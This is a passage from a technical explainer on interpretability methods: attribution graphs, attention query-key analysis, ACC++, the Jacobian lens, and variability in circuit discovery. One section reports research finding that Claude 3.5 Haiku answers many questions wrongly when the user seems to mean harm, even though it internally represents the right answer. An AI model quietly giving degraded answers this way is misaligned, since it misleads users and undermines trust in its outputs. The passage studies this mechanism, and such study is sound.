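where a is the weight's contribution to each logit and the variance uses the model's own probabilities p. A weight that adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.001. One that adds only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.1. The effectiveness of the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths make "utions" very unlikely.

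Large weights are sometimes helpful, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights promote parts of Chinese characters. But they suggest the wrong mechanism for a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, and attention nearly cancels them with an almost equal and opposite signal. Line breaks have only a small positive weight, while the strongest negative weights come from other kinds of blank space. Attention pushes the feature towards firing on both line breaks and other blank space, and the negative weights stop it from firing on the other blank space.

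Turner and colleagues removed much of the interference by sorting virtual weights by effectiveness. They could delete the least effective 70% while increasing the loss by only about 0.01, far less than when they deleted the smallest weights. But helpful and harmful weights remained mixed at moderate effectiveness, and nearly half of the weights they sampled helped on average. Removing interference would therefore still leave tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a simple description of the whole model. Parameter decomposition offers different units, but they expect interference there too, because multiplying a piece of one layer's weights by a piece of a later layer's also produces a virtual weight.

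## How attention chooses its targets, and why frozen attention hides it

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out the effects of the heads' queries and keys. If a feature influences the output only by changing which positions a head attends to, the graph has no edge for that influence.

### An influence without an edge

Suppose a model is answering a question with two options, A and B, and B is right. From the last token, one head reads two positions, one for each option. The content at option B adds 4 to the logit difference between "B" and "A", and the content at option A subtracts 4. A feature for correct answers is active at option B. Through the head's keys, this feature raises option B's attention score from 0 to 2.2, but it does not affect the head's values. Option A's score is 0.

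The softmax turns scores of 2.2 and 0 into weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the head contributes 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2. Without the correct-answer feature, both weights would be 0.5 and the contribution would be 0. A graph with frozen attention gives a different result:

| | Attention recomputed | Attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Feature for the letter B removed | −0.4 | −0.4 |
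| Correct-answer feature removed | 0 | 3.2 |

With frozen attention, the weight of an edge through a head is the product of the source feature's activation, the attention weight, and how strongly the head's values pass the feature on to the target. The last factor is zero for the correct-answer feature, so its edge weight is zero. In the graph, the letter B contributes 3.6 and the letter A contributes −0.4. These add up to exactly 3.2, leaving nothing for an error node, so a completeness score would not reveal that anything is missing.

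The score of 2.2 also depends on the query. It might come from a match between the correct-answer feature and a last-token feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. In that case, removing either feature brings the score back to 0. The two features form an AND gate, and the frozen graph omits both inputs.

Path patching doesn't have this problem, because the receiving head recomputes its attention. That is how Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. But their method works with whole heads, so it can show that one head changed another's queries without showing which property the queries and keys matched on. The neuron-tracing method RelP also holds attention patterns constant, so it has the same blind spot as attribution graphs.

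### Matching query features with key features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended Anthropic's attribution graphs to cover this. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of something at the query position and something at the key position. If a sparse autoencoder has rewritten both residual streams as features, the product splits into pairs:

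score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms with a constant or an error

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, a′ⱼ is that of feature j at the key position, and vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions. The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If the multiple-choice feature has an activation of 1, the correct-answer feature has an activation of 2, and the head matches their directions with a strength of 1.1, the pair contributes 1 × 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. The terms add up exactly to the score, and a researcher reads them in order of size. A negative term means that the pair reduces the head's attention to that key position.

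A list of pairs is useful only if the researcher knows which heads to look at. Kamath and colleagues therefore also split each edge of the graph into contributions from individual heads, which they call head loadings. For a source feature s at one position and a target feature t at another, one layer later, the part of the edge that goes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h

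where V_h and O_h are the value and output matrices of head h, and attention_h is the weight the head puts on the source position. Each term of the sum is one head's loading.

This works only between neighbouring layers. A signal that crosses many layers can pass through different chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. The researchers avoided this problem by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer. They had also tried learned replacements for the attention layers and autoencoders on attention outputs, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Unlike transcoders, however, residual-stream autoencoders don't keep edges through MLP layers linear, so an edge may hold only for the particular prompt.

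### From "Aunt Sally" to yellow bananas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which explains only that the model output "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". The feature pairs show that it attended there because the heads carrying this edge respond to names in general and also to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and produced generic aunt names instead.

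They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later one starts, as in the Hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many, which supports that explanation.

Several feature pairs can also independently make a head attend to the same token. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Mary", one pair matches "Mary" with the token that follows "Mary", and another matches aunt-and-uncle features with each other. The cross terms between the pairs are weak. If either pair alone is enough to keep the head attending there, removing one would change little, and the head's score would behave like an OR gate.

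A yes-or-no question gives the clearest case for looking at attention. Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from features on "banana". These inputs differ slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. The explanation lies in which attention heads carry the edges. Kamath and colleagues distinguish concordance heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, from discordance heads, which do so when they don't. Banana and yellow features together raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while banana and red features do the reverse.

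To test this, the researchers raised one "red" feature and lowered one "yellow" feature in only these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums. On "18+5=23?", features for numbers five apart interact with the feature for 5. The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first works out the right colour or sum and then compares it with the one in the question.

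Some of Kamath and colleagues' explanations are incomplete. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer forward match an "answer needed" signal at the last token with a correct-answer feature on the right option. To find out how the model had recognised the right option, they traced the correct-answer feature back to features for the year 1945 and the end of the Second World War, but error nodes hid the rest of what other tokens contributed.

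### Competition between positions

An attention weight depends on the scores of all the positions, because the softmax normalizes over all of them. In the two-option example, if another pair of features adds 3 to the scores of both options, the scores become 5.2 and 3, and the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. The new pair would be at the top of the list for option B, ahead of the pair that contributes 2.2, although it doesn't affect the weights. A pair that lowers the score of option A can matter as much as one that raises the score of option B, but someone who reads only the list for option B won't see it.

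Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores but not the pattern that results from the competition between them. The scores for all positions are available, including the negative terms, but a person has to search them for the ones that matter. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of behaviour that this method could miss. A head can follow the rule "attend to X if it is there, otherwise to Y" by scoring X higher than Y. The pairs for Y look the same whether or not X is present. The researchers do not know how often heads do this, because they have studied only one query token and one key token at a time.

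### How a harmful framing changes the answer

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), a collection of preliminary results, researchers used feature pairs to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to mean harm. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku answered only 62 correctly (48.1%).

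Random guessing would give about 50%. A model that reliably recognised the right answer and chose the other one would score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference with the choice than a consistent strategy of giving false answers.

Under the harmful framing, the model still usually represented the right answer as correct. When the researchers summed the correct-answer feature's activation over each option's tokens, the total was lower than without the framing, but in 93% of cases it was still higher for the right answer. However, the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the right option. As a result, the wrong letter was often already ahead in their output, before a later component, such as the last MLP layer, could have reversed a correct selection.

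The usual match between the need for an answer and the correct-answer feature was still there, but the feature pairs suggested that a second pair was interfering with it. The key in that pair was a feature that detects harm. The query was a feature that, in other text, is active when the model notices harm in a request and offers an alternative, which the researchers named "refuse and redirect". They compared this pair's interaction with those of 1,000 random feature pairs in one of the heads and found it was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature.

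If the second pair in the numerical example subtracts 2.5 from the score of option B, the scores become −0.3 and 0, the weights become about 0.43 and 0.57, and the head's contribution falls from 3.2 to −0.6, a slight preference for the wrong answer. But if the pair subtracts 2.5 from both options, the split between them doesn't change, so the mechanism works only if the harm feature is more active on the right answer than on the wrong one.

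Steering the refusal feature downwards brought accuracy back to 93%. Because the feature could also affect the output without changing attention, the researchers repeated the intervention only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, leaving the feature's other effects in place. They got the same result, and attention shifted back towards the right answers. This is good evidence that the feature acts through the queries, although they measured the recovery on the same 129 questions in which they had found the feature.

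The evidence on the key side is weaker. Lowering the harm feature on the right answer did not consistently restore accuracy. Raising it on the wrong answer, which should even out the scores, brought accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene in more layers and start earlier. They suggest that several features in many layers may represent harm, so suppressing one is not enough. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways they have not worked out.

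A graph with frozen attention could have shown part of this. It would include the letter features, their attention-weighted edges to the output, and perhaps the refusal feature as an active node. By comparing a question with and without the harmful framing, a researcher could have seen the edge from the right letter shrink and the edge from the wrong letter grow, which would have been evidence against a late reversal. But the graph would have no edge for the refusal feature's effect on those attention weights. The usual test of the graph, suppressing the feature while holding the attention patterns fixed, would leave the letter edges unchanged, so it could have seemed to confirm that the feature was irrelevant to the choice.

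The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful framing. Anthropic leaves open whether later training created the mechanism or used one that already existed. The refusal feature also has negative interactions with a feature for lists of medical symptoms, which may help explain why the model tends to send people with symptoms to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis.

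The heads in this study probably do more than select answers. When Luger and colleagues looked at an answer selection head on ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also took part in classifying sentiment and in dialogues between two speakers. Their best guess is that it has one general function, finding content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, but they can't yet describe this precisely enough to test it. If they are right, a refusal feature that interferes with this head could affect much more than test questions.

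### ACC++: using the head's own directions

A dictionary of features is expensive to train and leaves errors. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, obtain their units from the head itself. Their method, ACC++, applies singular value decomposition to the matrix that combines a head's queries and keys. This is a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with one direction for the query side, one for the key side, and a strength. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, the score becomes

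score = Σₖ (x_qᵀ uₖ) σₖ (vₖᵀ x_k)

where uₖ and vₖ are the paired directions and σₖ is the strength of the pair. The residual stream is also a sum, and ACC++ combines the two, treating each component's output along each direction as a separate candidate signal. For one head attending from one token to another, the procedure is:

1. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the head's directions.
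2. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients through the real softmax.
3. Remove the signal with the highest estimate and recompute the weight.
4. Repeat the removal until the weight falls below a threshold τ, and keep the removed signals as edges of the circuit.
5. Do the same on the key side, then trace the heads that sent the signals in the same way.

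The search starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. Suppose three signals add 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2 to the score of option B, which gives it a weight of 0.9, and τ is 0.6. Removing the largest signal lowers the weight to 0.67, and also removing the next lowers it to 0.55, which is below τ. The circuit therefore includes these two signals and leaves out the third.

Because the removals accumulate, ACC++ can find redundancy that removing each signal separately would miss. If two signals each add 5 to the score, removing one lowers the weight only from 0.99995 to 0.993. ACC++ has to remove both to bring the weight below the threshold, so it records both. It finds this redundancy only within one head. It misses a dormant backup head because the search starts from effects on the normal run, and such a head has none.

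Testing the attention weight after the softmax also accounts for competition between scores. A signal that raises all the scores equally doesn't change the weight, so it gets no credit. ACC, an earlier version of the method, used a linear stand-in for the softmax and chose components and directions separately, which produced much larger circuits. The table gives average circuit sizes for the indirect-object task.

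| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Franco and colleagues also tested pronoun choice and year completion. Across all tasks, the reduction ranged from 38% of the nodes, for Pythia on the indirect-object task, to 99% of the edges, for Gemma on pronouns. Most signals used only one of the head's directions. The smaller circuits still account for the attention decisions by the method's own criterion, and they overlap heavily with circuits found by patching. On the indirect-object task, removing some of the signals often measurably affected the model's performance while barely changing the residual stream.

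In GPT-2 small, the method traces the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had not done. Given "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal onto "Kelly" that is automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same property into the final word, and name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. On this prompt, at least, the key carries the indirect object's position in the pair, but the head relies on other signals when the names come in the opposite order.

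The descriptions are less certain than the connections. For each signal, a language model proposed a description based on the text that activated it most, and a judge model then checked the description against both that kind of text and random text. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the activating text. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing the test shows that a description carries some information about the signal, but not that it is correct. The share was lowest in the largest model, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

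ACC++ also stops at MLP layers. If an MLP sends a signal that directs a head's attention, the circuit includes the MLP but doesn't show what caused its output. In the two-option example, the method might find that an MLP marked option B as correct, but not how the MLP determined that.

### Replacing queries and keys with learned features

Another approach is to train features specifically to reproduce attention. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a LessWrong forum post, nuppal (2026) informally tested this on GPT-2 by training one transcoder for the queries and another for the keys at every layer. Each transcoder reads the residual stream, turns on about 10 to 20 features per token, and uses them to rebuild the query or key vectors of every head in the layer. Multiplying the rebuilt vectors gives the attention score, so apart from constant terms, each score is a sum over at most a few hundred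 feature pairs.

Attention scores multiply query features by key features, so errors in the two multiply as well. If the rebuilt query and key each have 90% of their correct strength, the score has only 81% of its correct strength. nuppal combines these transcoders with others for the values and the MLP layers to replace the whole model, so errors can build up in many more places.

The research group OpenMOSS has a more developed version of full replacement, which uses learned attention units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) alongside MLP transcoders. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and list the pairs of query and key features behind each unit's attention. Luger and colleagues point out that each unit writes in only one direction, so a single behaviour with a varied output, such as copying whatever token comes next, gets split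 among many units. The units' rules for choosing targets can also remain as complicated as those of ordinary heads.

### What each remedy costs, and how far to trust it

| | Kamath and colleagues | Franco and colleagues | nuppal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | Pair of autoencoder features | One component's output along one direction | Pair of learned query and key features |
| What remains unexplained | Error terms, and competition unless someone inspects it | What causes the MLPs' signals | Whatever the rebuilt queries and keys get wrong |
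| Preparation | Features for every layer | None beyond choosing τ | Two transcoders per layer for attention alone |
| Main test | Steering features and observing attention and answers | Removing signals until attention falls | Reproducing the attention patterns |

The table can't show which method is most accurate because the tests measure different things. Steering gives stronger evidence because it connects a feature pair to the model's answer, but researchers have done it on chosen examples and often had to intervene on many heads at once. ACC++ is automatic and takes little enough compute to run on every prompt in a dataset. However, its central test is whether a head stops attending to a token, and the answer may stay the same if other heads compensate. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes another way to find matching query and key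 features without training.

Even an accurate explanation of one attention decision may not generalise. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, the feature pairs matched a leading 1 with the three digits that followed, which suggested a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the feature pairs had not revealed.

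## Influence spread over many weak connections

Almost every method described so far ends by discarding the lowest-scoring edges, features or attention signals. This assumes that parts with small separate effects can't matter much together, which can be false even when nothing is redundant. Suppose a signal reaches the output through 200 edges, each edge contributes 0.004, and the researcher has set a cutoff of 0.01. The search drops all 200 edges, although together they contribute 0.8. The individual scores are correct, but applying the cutoff to each edge separately misses their combined effect.

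A search that deletes edges one at a time makes this mistake if, like ACDC, it applies its threshold only to the extra loss from the latest deletion. In the illustration, each deletion adds 0.004 to the loss, so the search makes 200 deletions. A limit of 0.01 on the total loss would stop it after two. With KL divergence as the loss, the early deletions add even less, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If that relation held up to a total loss of 0.8, the first deletion would add 0.00002 and the last about 0.008, which is still below the threshold.

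Ranking edges by score has the same weakness. An edge worth 0.02 ranks above all 200 weak ones, although together they contribute forty times as much. Attribution graphs avoid a fixed cutoff by keeping a share of the total influence, but the weak edges then crowd the graph. If strong edges supply another 0.2 in this example, a rule that keeps 80% of the influence must keep 150 of the weak edges.

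Testing the finished circuit for faithfulness would reveal that 0.8 was missing, whereas it would not reveal a missing redundant route. But the test wouldn't show which discarded edges had carried the signal. If half of the weak edges raised the output and half lowered it by the same amount, their effects would cancel and the test would not reveal that anything was missing.

It is uncertain how often trained networks work this way. In the indirect-object task, removing any one of the later MLP layers had little effect, while removing them all reversed the model's preference. Many small contributions would produce that pattern, but so would layers that compensate for one another.

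### Adding up all the routes

One way to avoid the cutoff is to measure a signal's total influence without dividing it among edges. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, which does this. They designed it to find which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing, not to repair circuit discovery.

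A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when each coordinate at an earlier layer ℓ changes slightly:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers starting positions t, all positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the derivative stops at the penultimate layer because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

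Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits gives a direction, called a lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a small amount of the "spider" vector to an activation makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" now or later. To read an activation, the researchers score it against all the lens vectors and list the highest-scoring tokens.

By the chain rule, this derivative is the sum of the contributions from every route between the two layers. In the earlier two-block network, where f₀ doubles its input and f₁ has a threshold, the four paths contribute 1, 2, 1 and 2 to the derivative of the output on an input of 2, for a total of 6. On an input of 0, f₁ is below its threshold, so the two paths through it contribute nothing and the derivative is 3. A lens averaged over both inputs would have a value of 4.5. If 200 routes each had a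 derivative of 0.004, they would together add 0.8, because the calculation has no step that drops small contributions.

The routes include those that change attention patterns, because the derivative passes through queries and keys as well as values. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version with fixed attention patterns. Its readouts were similar, and its lens vectors sometimes had a larger causal effect.

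An older tool, the logit lens, converts an intermediate activation into token scores as if it were already the final one, so it counts only the direct path, which supplies 1 of the 6 in the two-block network. Comparing it with the Jacobian lens therefore gives some idea of how much the indirect routes matter. On all six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step more reliably. On questions that require two steps, removing the Jacobian lens's vectors changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's vectors. The indirect routes seem to matter, but this comparison can't show whether they are many weak routes or a few strong ones.

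Like other gradient methods, the lens misses routes whose effects cancel and OR gates whose gradient is zero on every prompt in the average. A direction that raises a token's score in some contexts and lowers it in others may also get a value near zero. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts to separate what the model could generally output from how it uses a concept on one prompt.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

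The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify an animal that the text never names. In the middle layers, the lens readout included "spider". The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained, swapped the two amounts at every token position, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

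On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the answer matching the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" vector already contains some of the vector for "8", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

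Another experiment tested whether the lens captures the part of the activation that affects the answer. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split this representation into two parts, a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they held the lens part at its normal value. Much of the remainder's effect therefore depended on changing the lens part later in the network.

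### A format that many components read

Global workspace theory in neuroscience holds that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a workspace they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that lens vectors have a similar role in language models. A component writes "France" once, in a common format, and later components can use it to find a capital, a language or a continent.

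If this is right, the same exchange should work however the model is about to use the concept. The researchers tested 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers, and exchanged one item for another in the same way each time. The correct answer for the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Most of the successes were with countries, which had 42 out of 48 at normal strength, while numbers had none. The exchange failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or its working representation of them doesn't match the vectors for single number tokens. The evidence for a common format is good for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

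The model's weights also suggest that many components respond to these vectors. In the middle layers, an MLP layer responded up to about ten times as strongly to a lens vector as to a random direction, but no more strongly to the output directions of single neurons than to random ones. For 60–65% of neurons in these layers, the direction they responded to most strongly was a lens vector, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of this probably follows from the definition of a lens vector, which is made of derivatives that pass through the later layers and so tends to point in directions to which those layers respond.

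Intervening on attention heads gave evidence that doesn't rest on weights alone. The researchers zeroed the outputs of the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copied lens vectors from one position to another. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the readout remained, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2%. But when the researchers injected a concept into the model's activations and asked what it noticed, it named the concept 9% of the time instead of 54%.

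All this shows that a concept can have many readers, but not how much each one contributes to a particular answer. The change from 8 to 6 may have gone through hundreds of weak connections or a handful of strong ones.

### Computation that bypasses the workspace

Some computation doesn't depend on these vectors. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" vectors, the model identified the language as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks. A readout therefore shows that a concept is available, but not that the model is using it for the task.

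In another task, the model broke lines of text at a regular width, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens readout. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. More generally, removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. A researcher who relied on the lens to recover what a circuit had left out would miss the more routine computation.

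The lens also has vectors only for single-token concepts, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some readouts, and that the lens can't show how concepts combine, so a list containing "spider" and "legs" doesn't show whose legs they are.

Most of the attention to the paper's title comes from the question of whether language models have subjective experience, on which the paper takes no position. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), addresses consciousness directly. According to *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, the results don't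 show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The evidence about which components read a concept does not depend on the answer to that question.

### A weak edge with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens with attribution graphs mainly by purpose. A graph traces which earlier features caused an output on one prompt, while the lens shows which outputs an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. They don't report testing whether the lens recovers influence that pruning removes from a graph. The idea that it could is an inference from how the derivative adds up routes.

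One attribution graph used lens vectors as its nodes, for the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It contained the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49, in that order, along with a node for "doubled" that had a relatively weak edge to 42. Yet replacing the "doubled" vector with the "tripled" vector changed the model's answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. A search with a strict cutoff on edge strength might have discarded that connection.

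However, the edge measures only one step between neighbouring layers with attention patterns held fixed, while the exchange changed every token position across the upper half of the model. The rest of the effect could have passed through several weak edges, through changes in attention, or through the part of the activations that the lens vectors don't cover, which carried most of the influence in the graph. Neither the first addition nor the number 2 appeared as a named input, and exchanging the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer.

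Measuring total influence thus finds a concept but not the route by which it acts. A derivative of 0.8 could come from 200 routes worth 0.004 each or from one route worth 0.8. To tell these apart, a researcher has to intervene on the routes. Drawing the result as a circuit then requires the researcher to decide again which routes to leave out. The lens also doesn't explain what puts a concept into the workspace, which Gurnee and colleagues have not established.

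### A quotient that the output never reads

Knowing the route can change the explanation completely. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D says which digit, counting from zero on the right, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For example, 255 in base 16 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The networks had 10 layers and got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

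A network following the formula might compute B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. To look for these intermediate values, Darade and Thorat trained linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from a network's activations. At the token that gives D, a probe could predict B^D almost perfectly and the quotient N / B^D nearly as well, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The final answer became readable late in the network, at the output positions. But some of the intermediate values were almost as readable in untrained networks with random weights, so the probe results alone don't show that the trained network follows the formula step by step.

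To find out what the output positions get from the D token, the researchers replaced the keys and values that those positions read there with ones from another prompt. Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, where the quotient is about 15.9 and the answer is 15. The second prompt has 100 in place of 255, so the quotient is 6.25 and the answer is 6. If the output positions read the quotient, using the D token's keys and values from the second prompt should move the answer towards 6.

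In the experiment, replacements from prompts that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer. When the prompts differed only in D, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the D token contains the quotient, but the output positions read only the digit position from it.

This experiment tested probes, which find whatever correlates with a quantity. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, so a lens vector has at least some average effect on the output. But "Spanish" was also readable with the lens on prompts where changing it made no difference, so lens readings need the same kind of check.

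Darade and Thorat then searched backwards from the output for the connections between token positions that the network needed. They kept a connection only if blocking attention along it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, and used another rule to decide in how many layers to keep it. The resulting circuits had about 20% of the possible connections, counted layer by layer, and still got 93.40% of answers right. N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. The three networks' circuits shared 17 of the 18 connections that appeared in any of them. Varying the thresholds revealed no consistent place before the output where the three inputs came together.

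In this case the cutoff lost little, since the discarded connections together accounted for about 6.4 percentage points of accuracy. Defining each connection to cover all the attention heads in a layer probably limited the loss, because weak contributions from single heads can add up before the search applies its threshold. The researchers also blocked each connection in several layers at once, which matters because the layers partly compensate for one another. Blocking the output positions' access to the D token in the first two layers lowered accuracy by 27 points, and blocking it in the other eight lowered it by 9. Blocking it in all ten lowered accuracy by 68 points, almost twice the sum of the two separate drops.

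The circuit still doesn't explain how the network calculates a digit. It shows N, B and D reaching the output positions, where most of the arithmetic seems to happen, but Darade and Thorat did not analyze that computation. They don't rule out that the network recomputes the quotient there and uses it.

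## Different circuits found for the same behaviour

Darade and Thorat's three networks had nearly identical circuits, but searches in language models often produce much less similar circuits, even on the same model and task. Two searches can return circuits that share few edges but both pass the usual tests. This may happen because the model has several ways of doing the task, because the search or the tests are loose enough to accept many versions of one mechanism, or because the searches used prompts that the model handles in different ways.

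### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits that perform the same task with as few edges in common as possible. They used DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges, as Edge Pruning does. DiscoGP sets the edges outside the circuit to zero instead of giving them corrupted activations, so the circuit has to do the task with no signal from the rest of the model. After one search, they ran another with an added penalty for reusing edges:

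loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

The fidelity term falls as the circuit gets better at the task, the sparsity term falls as the circuit shrinks, and the completeness term falls as the model without the circuit gets worse. The overlap term is the sum of the mask values of all edges that the earlier search selected, divided by the number of edges in the graph. The λs weight the terms.

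On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46.

The researchers repeated the search on a task about Python documentation, six grammatical tasks, and a mixture of the six. Across all nine tasks, accuracy ranged from 91.3% to 100%, and the overlap between the two circuits' edges ranged from 4.1% to 11%. When they left out the penalty and changed only the random starting values, the overlap was still only 18.5–26.4%, so the penalty accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between the circuits.

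They also changed other methods in ways that should not matter. For ACDC, they changed the order in which the search visits heads within a layer. The table shows the results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, new starting values | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
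| ACDC, corrupted activations | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, matching all predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, task answer only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |

Each DiscoGP row covers 20 runs, so a small intersection is almost inevitable. An edge that each search finds with a probability of 80% has only a 1% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits. The figures of 20 and 11 therefore show only that few edges are in every circuit, and the circuits may still have a common core.

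The two Edge Pruning rows are more informative. 226 edges appeared in every circuit when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but only 35 did when the circuits just had to get the answer right. Some of the variety therefore comes from using a loose criterion. DiscoGP's accuracy score is also loose, because it only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one.

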